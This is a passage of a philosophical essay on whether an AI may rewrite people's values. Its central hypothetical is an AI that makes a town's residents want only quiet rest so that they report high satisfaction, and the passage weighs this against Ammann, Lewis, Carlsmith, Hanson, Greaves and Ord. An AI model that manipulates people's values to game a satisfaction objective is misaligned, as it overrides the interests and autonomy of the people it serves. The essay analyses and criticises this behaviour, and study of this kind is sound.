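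Häggström fears that these improvements soon lead to the electrodes or something equally absurd. An AI that followed our reflections step by step might then arrive at the outcome we wanted it to avoid. If we also kept rejecting that outcome, no future would be good enough for us. He doesn't know how serious the problem is, and thinks there may be a way around it.

The weak point is the claim that each step must be an improvement. People can want to climb a mountain without wanting to live in a world where they have climbed every mountain. Reaching a goal also tends to create new ones. Someone who learns the piano can then want to play with others, so the series need not end with nothing left to want. A commenter on Häggström's post suggested that the good lies in the whole sequence of choosing a goal, overcoming obstacles and looking back on how one has grown. If so, getting everything at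 once would leave out most of what people wanted.

None of this guarantees that people would reject a life of rest after reflection. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that complex values can lead to simple futures. If Crisp is right that people favour Haydn's life over the oyster's partly because they judge by the desires they happen to have, better-informed people might come to favour the oyster's. The score of 10 that quiet rest gets under the old values comes from before any such reflection, and nobody knows how much reflection would change it.

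### The realist view

For a moral realist, neither the pill nor the rewriting changes what is good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* counts among our ordinary intuitions the idea that a drug could change someone's moral opinions without changing what is right, and it uses extrapolated volition to preserve that intuition. A realist can explain the intuition more simply, because she thinks what is right never depended on anyone's opinions.

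A realist can also be a hedonist, and so may approve of the rewritten town. Either way, a realist treats the residents' opinions as evidence about what is good, and that evidence may be reliable or unreliable. Some new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. If they did learn something, people without children have a reason to listen to them.

Pettigrew describes a case where someone shouldn't defer to his later beliefs. A person who has just eaten magic mushrooms knows that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space. That gives him no reason to believe it now, because the drug would produce the feeling wherever he was. The AI would likewise have made the townspeople love rest whether or not rest was good for them, so their love of it gives a realist no evidence that it is good for them. The old values also have an imperfect history, since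 people got them partly from evolution and upbringing, but nobody chose those values because they were easy to satisfy.

Pettigrew rejects this kind of realism as a general solution because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but finds it implausible that there is also a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. In the town, though, a realist only has to believe that a life with health, love and work is better than one with nothing but rest, which is a much easier comparison than the one between physics and music.

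In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky asks people who believe in a morality beyond human beings what they would do if it required them to kill. Someone who would refuse seems to be relying on her own values. A realist can reply that her confidence that killing is wrong is good evidence against the supposed morality. But then she is using her present values to find out what is good, and she can trust them only as far as she trusts the way she came to hold them.

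## What separates rewriting values from persuading and educating

Most people got their values from parents, teachers, friends, books and luck, and few chose the process. If changing someone's values were always wrong, raising a child would be wrong. Anyone who objects to what the AI did in the town therefore needs a test that rules out rewriting values but allows ordinary upbringing, argument and experience.

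### Ammann's argument

Nora Ammann proposes judging a change in values by how it happened, not by which values it produced. Her *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* rests on three premises.

The first is that people's values really change. Everyone sooner or later meets something entirely new to them, and deciding how much it matters adds to their values. People also refine the values they have. In one of Ammann's examples, Clara thinks honesty means not saying false things, and later decides that it also means not misleading people with true ones. She could have refined her idea of honesty in some other way, so Ammann doesn't think the new value was already contained in the old one.

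A critic could reply that only people's means change, as when a rail strike makes someone take the bus, while their deepest values stay fixed. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper value, such as pleasure, to explain away any change, so the critic's explanation doesn't explain much.

Ammann's second premise is that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, whatever the new values are. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann thinks this is because Daniel could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process at any time. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value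 change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if the person lacks this control or something significantly impedes it.

Legitimacy can be a matter of degree. Finley falls in love with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for a new interest either, and the company may have designed the system to be hard to stop using. Ammann places this case between the other two.

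The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will get better at it. So far, experiments support this more clearly for opinions than for values. Ammann concludes that designers must prevent AI from causing illegitimate changes and from blocking legitimate ones.

The argument relies on its second premise to distinguish the town from a school. Ammann calls her criterion a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

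### Comparing the tests on five cases

Some rival tests match common definitions of manipulation, such as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or influence that works because she doesn't notice it. Neither definition covers everything people call manipulation. For example, a man who sulks until his wife gives in is sulking openly, and he gives her a reason of sorts.

In a 2024 essay on C. S. Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that when one person influences another's values, it matters how the influence works and whether the person being influenced consents, understands what she is getting into, and is free to leave. Other possible tests are whether she approves afterwards and whether her values would have changed in the same way without the influence.

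Five cases show where these tests disagree:

- A teacher gets a class of bored ten-year-olds to love poetry.
- A cult makes its members love jazz, as in Elsa's case.
- A man chooses to take an antidepressant, and some months later he cares more about his friends and less about promotion.
- A chatbot openly tries to change people's minds, says only true things, and always succeeds.
- The townspeople learn exactly what permanent rewriting would do to them, and all of them vote for it.

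| Test | Teacher | Cult | Antidepressant | Chatbot | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they consent beforehand? | Hardly | To joining, not to the methods | Yes | To talking, not to the result | Yes |
| Do they approve afterwards? | Yes | While they stay | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Did reasons change their values? | Partly | No | No | Apparently | No |
| Was the influence open? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
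| Would their values have changed this way anyway? | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Could they steer and reverse the change? | Mostly | No | Mostly | Unclear | No |

Two of these tests can't distinguish the teacher from the cult. Both the students and the cult members approve of the change afterwards, and their values probably wouldn't have changed in the same way without the influence. Comparing people with how they would otherwise have developed measures how much they were influenced, but not whether the influence was acceptable.

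Consent is a good test for the antidepressant case but a poor one for the teacher's. Carlsmith points out that a young child may have no settled values for an adult to consult. Adults also can't fully understand some changes in advance. Daniel, for example, can't know what it's like to love jazz until he does. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whom Ammann draws on, thinks he can still be rational in pursuing that change, because he is acting on a partial grasp of something good.

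If only reasons may change people's values, the antidepressant is unacceptable, and so is much of what a good teacher does through enthusiasm and repetition. The man's reasons for *choosing* the drug don't distinguish his case from the townspeople's, because they could have had reasons for their vote too. Still, it matters how values are changed. Carlsmith is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He thinks this difference would matter even if some values were objectively true, just as a Christian can believe Christianity is true without approving of the Inquisition.

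Openness alone isn't enough, because an AI could announce that it was going to rewrite everyone and then do it.

The chatbot is harder to judge. Suppose it convinces a woman to leave her job and care for her parents. If it could just as easily have convinced her of the opposite, her agreement is no better evidence than Karl's approval after hypnosis. If it can persuade people only when it has the better case, being unable to resist it is no worse than being unable to resist a mathematical proof. Researchers could test which is true by randomly assigning people to chatbots that argue for opposite sides. Even a chatbot that passed this test could still choose which true things to mention and which subjects to raise.

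Ammann's criterion gives the expected answers for the teacher, the cult and the antidepressant, but it may be too strict about changes that people can't undo. A reader of her sequence compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Becoming a parent is similar. Ammann sees the appeal of allowing such changes if a wiser version of the person would accept them, but she doubts anyone knows what that version would say. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out.

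The vote is also flawed because adults can't consent for the town's future children, and the AI may have influenced how people voted. Offering to reverse the change later wouldn't help much, since people who want only quiet rest would turn the offer down. In a better trial, everyone's old values would return automatically after a year, and people would be asked again whether they wanted the change while they remembered both lives. They would make the final decision by their old values, but they could refuse a permanent change after experiencing it.

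An illegitimate change can still be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can be stopped only with a dart that makes him permanently kind. If shooting him dead would be permissible, using the dart presumably is too. But it would not be permissible to use the dart on a harmless eccentric who stacks paperclips in her garden. The townspeople were not threatening anyone either, so the AI's change to their values cannot be justified this way.

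### Lewis on the power to shape later generations

C. S. Lewis was more concerned with the people doing the shaping. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that humanity's power to remake itself is really the power of some people "to make other men what they please". Suppose one generation learned to determine its descendants' values through selective breeding, conditioning and propaganda. Later generations might inherit wonderful machines, but they would be weaker, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines. Lewis expects a few hundred people, whom he calls the Conditioners, to have this power over billions.

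Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thinks the Conditioners would differ from them in two ways. First, the Conditioners would succeed. Plato and Locke had strange plans for raising children, and Lewis is grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate to follow them. Second, and more importantly, traditional teachers were subject to the moral law they taught, which Lewis calls the *Tao* and believes is objective. They handed on what they had received, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners would stand outside that law and decide what kind of conscience other people should have. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Lewis compares this kind of education to a poultry keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

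Lewis argues that even if the Conditioners weren't wicked, they couldn't use their sense of duty to guide them, because they would be deciding whether anyone should go on having one. Once they regarded every moral motive as something they could manufacture, they would have only their impulses left. Other people's happiness would then depend on whether those impulses happened to be kind.

Carlsmith thinks the Conditioners could judge by the values they already have, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, without needing an objective moral law. He also thinks Lewis's argument proves too much, because it implies that if there is no such law, a father who teaches his son to share is a small tyrant.

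Carlsmith also objects that Lewis confuses changing a person with deciding who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. Nobody has tampered with Alice's mind, and Bob is as free as anyone else, even though the person who diverted the boulder knew what Bob would choose.

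That objection doesn't apply to the AI in the town, which changed people who already existed and had values of their own. The AI also fits Lewis's picture of the poultry-keeper. It doesn't care about quiet rest, and would have made people love chess if that had scored higher. So another useful test is whether a teacher holds the values she teaches and lets others criticise her by them. Many good teachers would pass, but so might a cult leader who believes what he preaches, so this test can supplement Ammann's criterion but not replace it.

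### Three Worlds Collide

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat their own conscious children and think this is morally right. The Super Happies, who are far more advanced than humanity, have abolished suffering among themselves and want to abolish it in humans too. They are sincere, open about their plans and willing to change themselves as well.

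The Super Happies propose a compromise between the values of all three species, with compensation for each change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became conscious, and the other two species would adopt this milder custom. Humans would also give up pain and sorrow.

The novella has two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity goes through with the change. In the "True Ending", the crew blows up a star to cut the Super Happies off from the rest of humanity, which kills billions of people. Yudkowsky says that he wrote the story partly to illustrate points about metaethics, and that it was widely popular and widely criticised.

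According to an unsigned essay, All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions to the story is that the Normal Ending is better. The essay attributes this to the fact that the Super Happies have friends, make new things and explore. They met the humans only because they had come to investigate something unusual. The usual objection to a life of pure pleasure, that it leaves out friendship, creativity and discovery, therefore doesn't apply to them. It may be reasonable to prefer being a dissatisfied Socrates to being a satisfied pig, but it is much harder to explain why someone would refuse to be a satisfied Archimedes.

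Readers who prefer this ending are comparing it with one in which billions die, and they might choose differently if humanity could refuse and go home. Some readers also noticed an inconsistency in the True Ending, where the humans sacrifice billions to avoid being changed but let the Super Happies change the Babyeaters. One could defend this in the same way as the dart, since the Babyeaters are killing conscious children, but the Super Happies could reply that human children suffer too.

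By Ammann's criterion, the change is illegitimate however good the result, because humans can't refuse or reverse it. Still, the readers' reaction suggests that many people care a great deal about the result. That reaction offers little support for rewriting the values of the town's residents, because they lose most of what makes the Super Happies' lives attractive.

### Hanson on changing values

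The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear what AI will do to human values forget how much those values change anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he makes three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy.
3. That rate will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

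If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values with or without AI, perhaps within our lifetimes.

Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases Hanson's debates with the researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who both worry more about AI than he does. Hanson says that argument has rarely changed people's values. Values spread because some cultures grew and others copied them. Many of our ancestors would be shocked that we don't worship their gods, that we talk back to our elders and that we put romance before family duty. Hanson believes that most people would have voted against such changes if they had foreseen them, and that progress has depended partly on people not foreseeing them.

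Few people today wish their ancestors had been able to keep everyone's values from changing. Hanson thinks it would be unfair for us to do that to our descendants. He compares it to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he includes AIs among those descendants and says they should be free to choose what they become.

Hanson also asks which values people want to protect. Someone may not mind if a particular song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music. She may even accept the end of music if people still enjoy something complex that takes skill. Hanson sees no principle for deciding how broadly to define the values she wants to protect.

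Hanson also doesn't think different values have to mean conflict. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers, he argues that people live in peace with strangers because of trade, contracts, law and treaties, which require much less than shared values. He recommends that people and robots live intermingled under the same institutions. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes part of the fear of AI to a general fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

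Mowshowitz replies that an ancient Greek who had time to reflect would approve of most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Grace suggests that the deepest values, such as enjoying one's experiences, have changed little. Hanson answers that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do.

In another essay, Carlsmith objects to the appeal to our ancestors. We are glad that the Greeks didn't make us more like them, but almost anyone would be glad to have their own values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had steered history away from their values. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't control our values. If so, they lost nothing they would have wanted to keep. If they would still be horrified, their example gives us a reason to control the future more,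 not less.

Hanson's argument is also mainly about descendants, while the AI in the town changes living people. His principle that people should choose what they become counts against that AI. But he can still ask how AI differs from employers, advertisers and governments, which already change living people's values without permission.

### Speed, a single author and easy satisfaction

One possible difference is that AI could change values much faster than persuasion or education does. Hanson finds the fastest scenarios implausible and, according to Lantz, thinks people could adapt even if the economy doubled every year. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice a change and resist it. If the AI took thirty years to make the townspeople want only rest, and they had no way to stop it, the slow pace wouldn't make the change acceptable.

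Another answer is that a single AI could control everything that shapes people. A child normally hears different things from her parents, teachers and friends, and can use what one says to question another. Lewis's obstinate nurses and mothers help protect her in the same way. Hanson grants that a single dominant AI would be less likely to respect older humans' property rights than a whole changing world would be. But using many AIs wouldn't help if they were all rewarded for the same change. Ten competing companies could each train an assistant to maximise satisfaction, and all ten assistants might learn to lower people's expectations.

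The most convincing difference is what the AI selects for. If Hanson is right about history, values spread when they help the people who hold them to survive, raise children, work together or attract imitators. That process is often cruel and doesn't select for what is good, but it does keep values tied to their consequences, because a community that stopped caring about food or children would not last. The AI in the town selects values that are easy to satisfy, and it can keep the residents alive even if they care little about staying alive.

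Hanson dismisses the idea of a future devoted to paperclips because he can't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour it. The same reasoning suggests that a town of people who want only rest would not arise or last without an AI to protect it from competition. According to the podcast The Trajectory, Hanson later warned that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilisations robust. That concern gives him a reason of his own to object to the town.

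Rulers and employers have also encouraged people to be content with little, as Hanson could point out, and people can object to that for the same reason. But a ruler who teaches hungry peasants not to complain still has to deal with their hunger, while an AI that can rewrite people could remove their wish to eat and feed them through a tube.

### AI that holds people to outdated values

If people's values need to adapt to changing circumstances, an AI can also harm them by keeping their values the same. Ammann argues that a society would be authoritarian if it arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them, even if it satisfied all their present wishes. She cites Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is right or valuable.

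An AI could change what people value without trying to influence anyone. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, which happens when people express a value as something simple and explicit, such as a grade average or a daily step count. They then focus on what the measure captures and stop noticing the rest. An AI that sorts job applications by a firm's existing criteria may apply them more consistently than a human recruiter would. But the recruiter might meet an unusual candidate and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong qualities.

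In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a related problem mathematically. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of that person's values. The estimate lags because it partly reflects what the person used to value, and the assistant's influence pulls the person back towards that estimate. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and experience pulls the person towards the values that would suit them best.

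Suppose the best-suited values move by *v* each year, and experience closes a fraction *w* of the gap between them and the person's values. Let *α* be the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* the rate at which it updates its estimate. If we leave out chance and the influence of other people, the model's rules imply that the gap settles at

gap = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

With *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, a person without an assistant stays 2 units behind. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1 increases the gap to 6. If the assistant updates faster, with *λ* = 0.8, the gap is only 2.5.

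The person may not notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. They conclude that fixed, strong alignment could lock people and groups into values that no longer serve them, and that assistants should adapt over time.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it isn't evidence that real assistants do. It also assumes that each situation has a set of values that suits it best. But values that suit a situation may still be bad, like those that help someone fit in under a dictatorship. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people sometimes have a moral duty to resist what their society is becoming.

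Faster updating also would not remove the incentive in the town, because an assistant could still gain by making people's latest values easier to satisfy. To meet Ammann's criterion, an assistant would have to leave people able to change without choosing the direction for them.

That may be difficult even for an assistant that aims only to be helpful. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit his present tastes, he may never discover the one that would have changed him. He loses little if he also has friends who drag him to concerts. But if the assistant chooses nearly everything he reads and hears, he may never find out that there were other things he could like.

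## When rewritten values would amount to a catastrophe

An AI that keeps George from finding a new hobby does him a small harm, but one that makes a whole town stop caring about health, family and work does much greater harm, at least by the residents' former values. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on what the residents have lost and on which of the word's several meanings we use.

### What counts as a catastrophe

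Most people think of a catastrophe as death and destruction. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a loose definition of this kind from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who in 2008 described a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They considered a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion too small to count, but one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion large enough.

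Suppose the AI ran the whole world instead of one town, and permanently made everyone want only quiet rest. As long as it kept people alive and the economy running, this would not be a catastrophe by those figures.

The philosopher Evan Williams distinguishes the material catastrophes that victims suffer from the *moral catastrophes* of the societies responsible, which involve serious wrongdoing. If changing people's values without their consent is a serious enough wrong, the people who deployed the AI might share in a moral catastrophe even if everyone it changed was better off.

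Bostrom's best-known definition of an *existential catastrophe* covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's shorter version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions concern the future and don't require anyone to suffer. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child may be perfectly happy that day, but the decision can ruin the rest of its life.

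What counts as "desirable" or as "potential" depends on what one thinks is valuable. Someone who thinks a life of contented rest is as good as any other will deny that the AI destroyed anything desirable. So we cannot settle the argument about welfare by calling the rewritten world an existential catastrophe, because we have to settle it before we know whether the term applies.

### Value, expected value and potential

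Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several ways to define existential catastrophe precisely. Under one definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living soon after a seemingly permanent dictatorship took over could not be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe under this definition, because the regime might still fall.

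Greaves prefers to judge by what one could expect beforehand. Let *V* be the expected value of the future before the event, *V*_C its expected value if the event happens, and *V*_X its value if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*V* − *V*_C > *α*(*V* − *V*_X)

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves says one might choose 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

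*V*_C has to measure what the event would cause, not what it would reveal. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made impossible to overthrow, while a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it. If the resistance discovered the truth, its expectations would collapse, but the discovery would not make the future any worse. Similarly, a visitor who learned that the rewritten people would never change back would be learning of a catastrophe that had already happened.

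Defining a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential can exclude the rewriting of everyone's values. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the rewriting destroys none of it, because people are still physically able to get up and mend their roofs. Greaves rejects this reading with the example of a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible under the dictatorship, but the takeover was surely a catastrophe.

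Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. The rewritten world would score very high on that measure, since its people lack a better life only because they won't pursue one. She rejects this reading too, because humanity is not expected to act well in many of the disasters that worry people. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

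### A dystopia that its people want

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord groups existential catastrophes by what sort of future they leave. There may be no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains how he divides these further by how many of the people living there want them:

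- Nobody wants an *undesired dystopia*. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.
- Some people want an *enforced dystopia* and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
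- Most people want a *desired dystopia*.

Ord's examples of the last kind are worlds that never recognise some important injustice, worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds where people replace themselves with something much less valuable without realising it, such as machines that can't feel.

If the rewritten world is a dystopia, it belongs with these examples, and the religious one is the closest to it. But Ord's machines would be a disaster on almost any theory of welfare, because nobody would be left whose life could go well or badly, whereas the rewritten people can feel, and they feel content. People in the first and third examples have also made a mistake about morality or about machines, which they might correct by learning more, while the rewritten people need not be mistaken about any ordinary fact.

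The people whose values the AI changed also didn't choose their dystopia. Ord's categories describe how people feel about the world they live in, so the AI could turn an undesired dystopia into a desired one by changing only its inhabitants.

### Whether most of the value would be gone

The argument for calling this an existential catastrophe has two premises:

1. The rewritten world would have much less value than humanity could otherwise have expected.
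2. It would stay that way.

If both are true, the AI has destroyed most of the value of the future, which is what an existential catastrophe is.

The numbers from the town case show how much the first premise depends on whose values one uses. Suppose the same scores apply to the whole world, extinction would score 0, and each point of satisfaction is worth one point of value. Suppose also that the world would have gone on as it was without the AI's intervention.

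| Whose values | Before | After rewriting | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old values | 50 | 10 | −80% |
| New values | 40 | 95 | +138% |

Rewriting is an existential catastrophe by the old values if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. By the new values, it is what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that raises the expected value of the future to about double what it was, or more. Greaves treats value as fixed and lets only the probabilities change. That is reasonable for a war or a pandemic, but here two groups of people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the event was a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe.

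One way out is to stop asking which people are right and look at what makes lives go well. The theories of welfare discussed earlier give these verdicts on a world of permanent quiet rest:

| Theory | Is most of the value gone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | No | People judge their lives excellent |
| Desire fulfilment (satisfaction reading) | No | People get what they want |
| Preferences (object reading) | Yes | Family, work and health are still good, and people have little of them |
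| Hedonism | Depends | Rest may be much less pleasant than other available lives |
| Hedonism that requires variety | Yes | More of the same rest adds nothing new |
| Objective list | Yes | People have little love, knowledge or achievement |
| Antifrustrationism | No | People have few frustrated desires |

A desire theorist might try to change the second verdict by saying that desires still count after the AI has deleted them. She could then say that the AI did a terrible thing to the people alive at the time of the rewriting, who once wanted families and work. But people born later would never have had the old desires, and in a long future they would be nearly everyone. She would therefore have to adopt the object reading to say that the AI destroyed most of the value of the future.

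Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a family of views on which the rewritten world looks better. One, which they trace to Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, holds that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, someone absorbed in music or deep in meditation craves nothing, so her state could not be improved, even by adding pleasure. If quiet rest is like that, the AI has given everyone about the best life possible.

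These views would condemn the same world if somebody else in it were suffering. *Venn diagrams* gives the example of a desired dystopia where huge numbers of wild animals or digital minds suffer and nobody helps them because nobody sees a problem. People who want only rest might not care how their food is produced. If billions of animals lived in misery to supply it, the humans' contentment would not justify that misery. If there were enough suffering, this world would be a *suffering risk*, or s-risk, come true. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

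The AI's objective makes such neglect more likely because it measures only what the surveyed people report. The AI gains nothing by protecting people outside the survey, and it may gain by making the surveyed people stop worrying about them.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can argue the reverse, that if far better experiences are available than any human now has, people who hold on to their old values may be the ones who waste the future.

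The EA Forum's entry supports part of this. According to the entry, a world where everyone forever lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because it could fall far short of a world designed for good experiences. Suppose the best possible life contained twenty times as much pleasure as life in a repaired town. Permanently staying with ordinary human life would then give up 95% of the attainable pleasure. That would be a worse loss by the hedonist's standard than the 80% loss from rewriting is by the old values.

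But this reply doesn't defend what the AI did. The AI picked quiet rest because people could easily be satisfied with it, not because it was the most pleasant life possible. If rest is only about as pleasant as ordinary life, the people whose values were rewritten have lost the same 95%, and they no longer want anything better. A hedonist who cares how much pleasure is missed should therefore fear a satisfaction-maximising AI almost as much as an objective list theorist does.

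The reply works better for an AI that maximises pleasure itself. Even then, refusing its offer would not always be a catastrophe on Greaves's definition, which compares what happens with what people could have expected. If there was never much chance of the blissful future, refusing it loses little expected value and is better described as missing a eucatastrophe. If the chance was substantial and the refusal ended it for good, a hedonist would be right to call the refusal an existential catastrophe.

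But people can refuse the change now and still accept it later. A generation that keeps its values can study the question further and let its grandchildren decide, whereas a permanent rewriting stakes the whole future on hedonism being true. The hedonist can object that people who live and die in the meantime miss the bliss they could have had. But if the future is very long, the delay loses only a small part of the pleasure available. Ord argues similarly that there is little reason to rush into space travel, because although galaxies drift out of reach every year, the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion. Someone who is fairly confident but not certain that hedonism is true therefore still has good reason to wait.

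### Whether anyone would undo it

Rewriting people's values without causing suffering can at most remove the value of the years it lasts. If humanity would otherwise live for a million years and the rewriting wore off after a hundred, an 80% loss of value during that century would be less than 0.01% of the total. So painless rewriting, unlike an event that creates enormous suffering in a short time, has to last a long time to be an existential catastrophe.

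The argument that such a dystopia would last is that people whose values had been rewritten would not want to leave it, and would vote against anyone who tried to restore their old values. In an enforced dystopia, by contrast, many people hate the regime and some may organise against it, and in an undesired one, everyone would welcome a way out. The AI would also have a reason to keep the rewritten people as they are, because its score would fall if they changed back.

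This shows that the people wouldn't reverse the change on purpose, but values can change without anyone intending it. The most obvious difficulty for the AI is children. Changing what adults care about doesn't by itself change their children's inborn dispositions, and a child raised by listless parents might still become curious, ambitious or lonely. Huxley's government has to condition every generation from the start. The AI would have to do the same or alter human biology, so the new values would last only if the AI kept working for as long as people exist. If it broke down after two hundred years, the old values might return in some form within a few generations, provided anyone survived losing the system that fed them.

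People might also stop having children. Those who want only quiet rest have little reason to raise any, and an objective that rewards average satisfaction gives the AI no reason to encourage them. The last person would then die a century or so later. Humanity would have gone extinct prematurely, which is an existential catastrophe by both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, although those who think extinction is no great loss would still not be troubled. Extinction is a more certain way for the change to become permanent than the other, because it requires no lasting control over anyone.

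A small chance of recovery would make little difference. With a 1% chance that humanity soon returned to its earlier course, the expected score by the old values would rise only from 10 to 10.4. The argument therefore holds even if the rewriting could be undone, as long as recovery is unlikely.

### Where the verdict changes

The figures below use the same arithmetic to show how much the case has to change before it stops being an existential catastrophe. They assume the old values, a threshold of 50% and a starting score of 50, so the loss has to exceed 25 points to count as one.

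| What varies | Still an existential catastrophe if |
|---|---|
| Share of humanity rewritten | More than 62.5% |
| Chance of soon returning to the old course | Less than 37.5% |
| Score of the new way of life by the old values | Below 25 |

These cut-offs come from invented scores and would change with a different threshold. They also treat each factor separately, although the factors affect one another. If the AI rewrote the values of 70% of humanity, the remaining 30% could object, offer help and perhaps switch the AI off, so the chance of recovery would be much higher than if it had rewritten everyone's values.

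In the case of the original town, scale matters most. If the town had 10,000 residents in a world of eight billion people, even the complete loss of everything they valued would reduce humanity's present welfare by only about one part in 800,000. That can be a disaster for the town, but it is an existential catastrophe only if it spreads, for instance because the company that built the AI sees the excellent survey results and sells the system to every other town.

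The third line depends on how deep the change goes and how rich the new life is. An AI that changed only the world's taste in music would barely change the score. One that gave people the values of the Super Happies, who have friends, make things and explore, might leave a world that people with the old values would rate at 40. They would have lost a good deal, including sorrow over real losses, but not most of what they cared about. The verdict changes somewhere between that world and the world of quiet rest, at a point that depends largely on how much of the old life one considers essential. An objective list theorist would look for love, knowledge and achievement in the new life, and could approve of it even without any particular custom, art or religion that people now value.

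Convergence Analysis recommends reserving the term "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's potential, so lesser permanent losses would need another name. That seems sensible for rewritten values too, since an AI that permanently deprived humanity of a fifth of what it valued would do enormous harm without causing an existential catastrophe.

### Reaching the same place gradually

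People could end up content with a diminished life even if nobody builds an AI with a satisfaction survey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future through many ordinary decisions to use AI. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change the previous section described, co-wrote the paper.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and customers influence them deliberately. People also have a less visible influence because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, who then have money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments will have less reason to look after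 people, and each will face pressure to use AI because its rivals do.

Their account of culture comes closest to value rewriting. Destructive ways of life have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them. But once AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and select among them, an idea can spread even if it ruins the people who believe it. AI could also test variants much faster than people can learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues say society took years to understand mass spam and social media addiction, and they expect harder cases, including AI partners that people find enchanting.

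The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever and surrounded by art made for them, but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. The paper compares this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people may struggle to afford land, energy and food, even while entertainment and mood-lifting drugs are plentiful.

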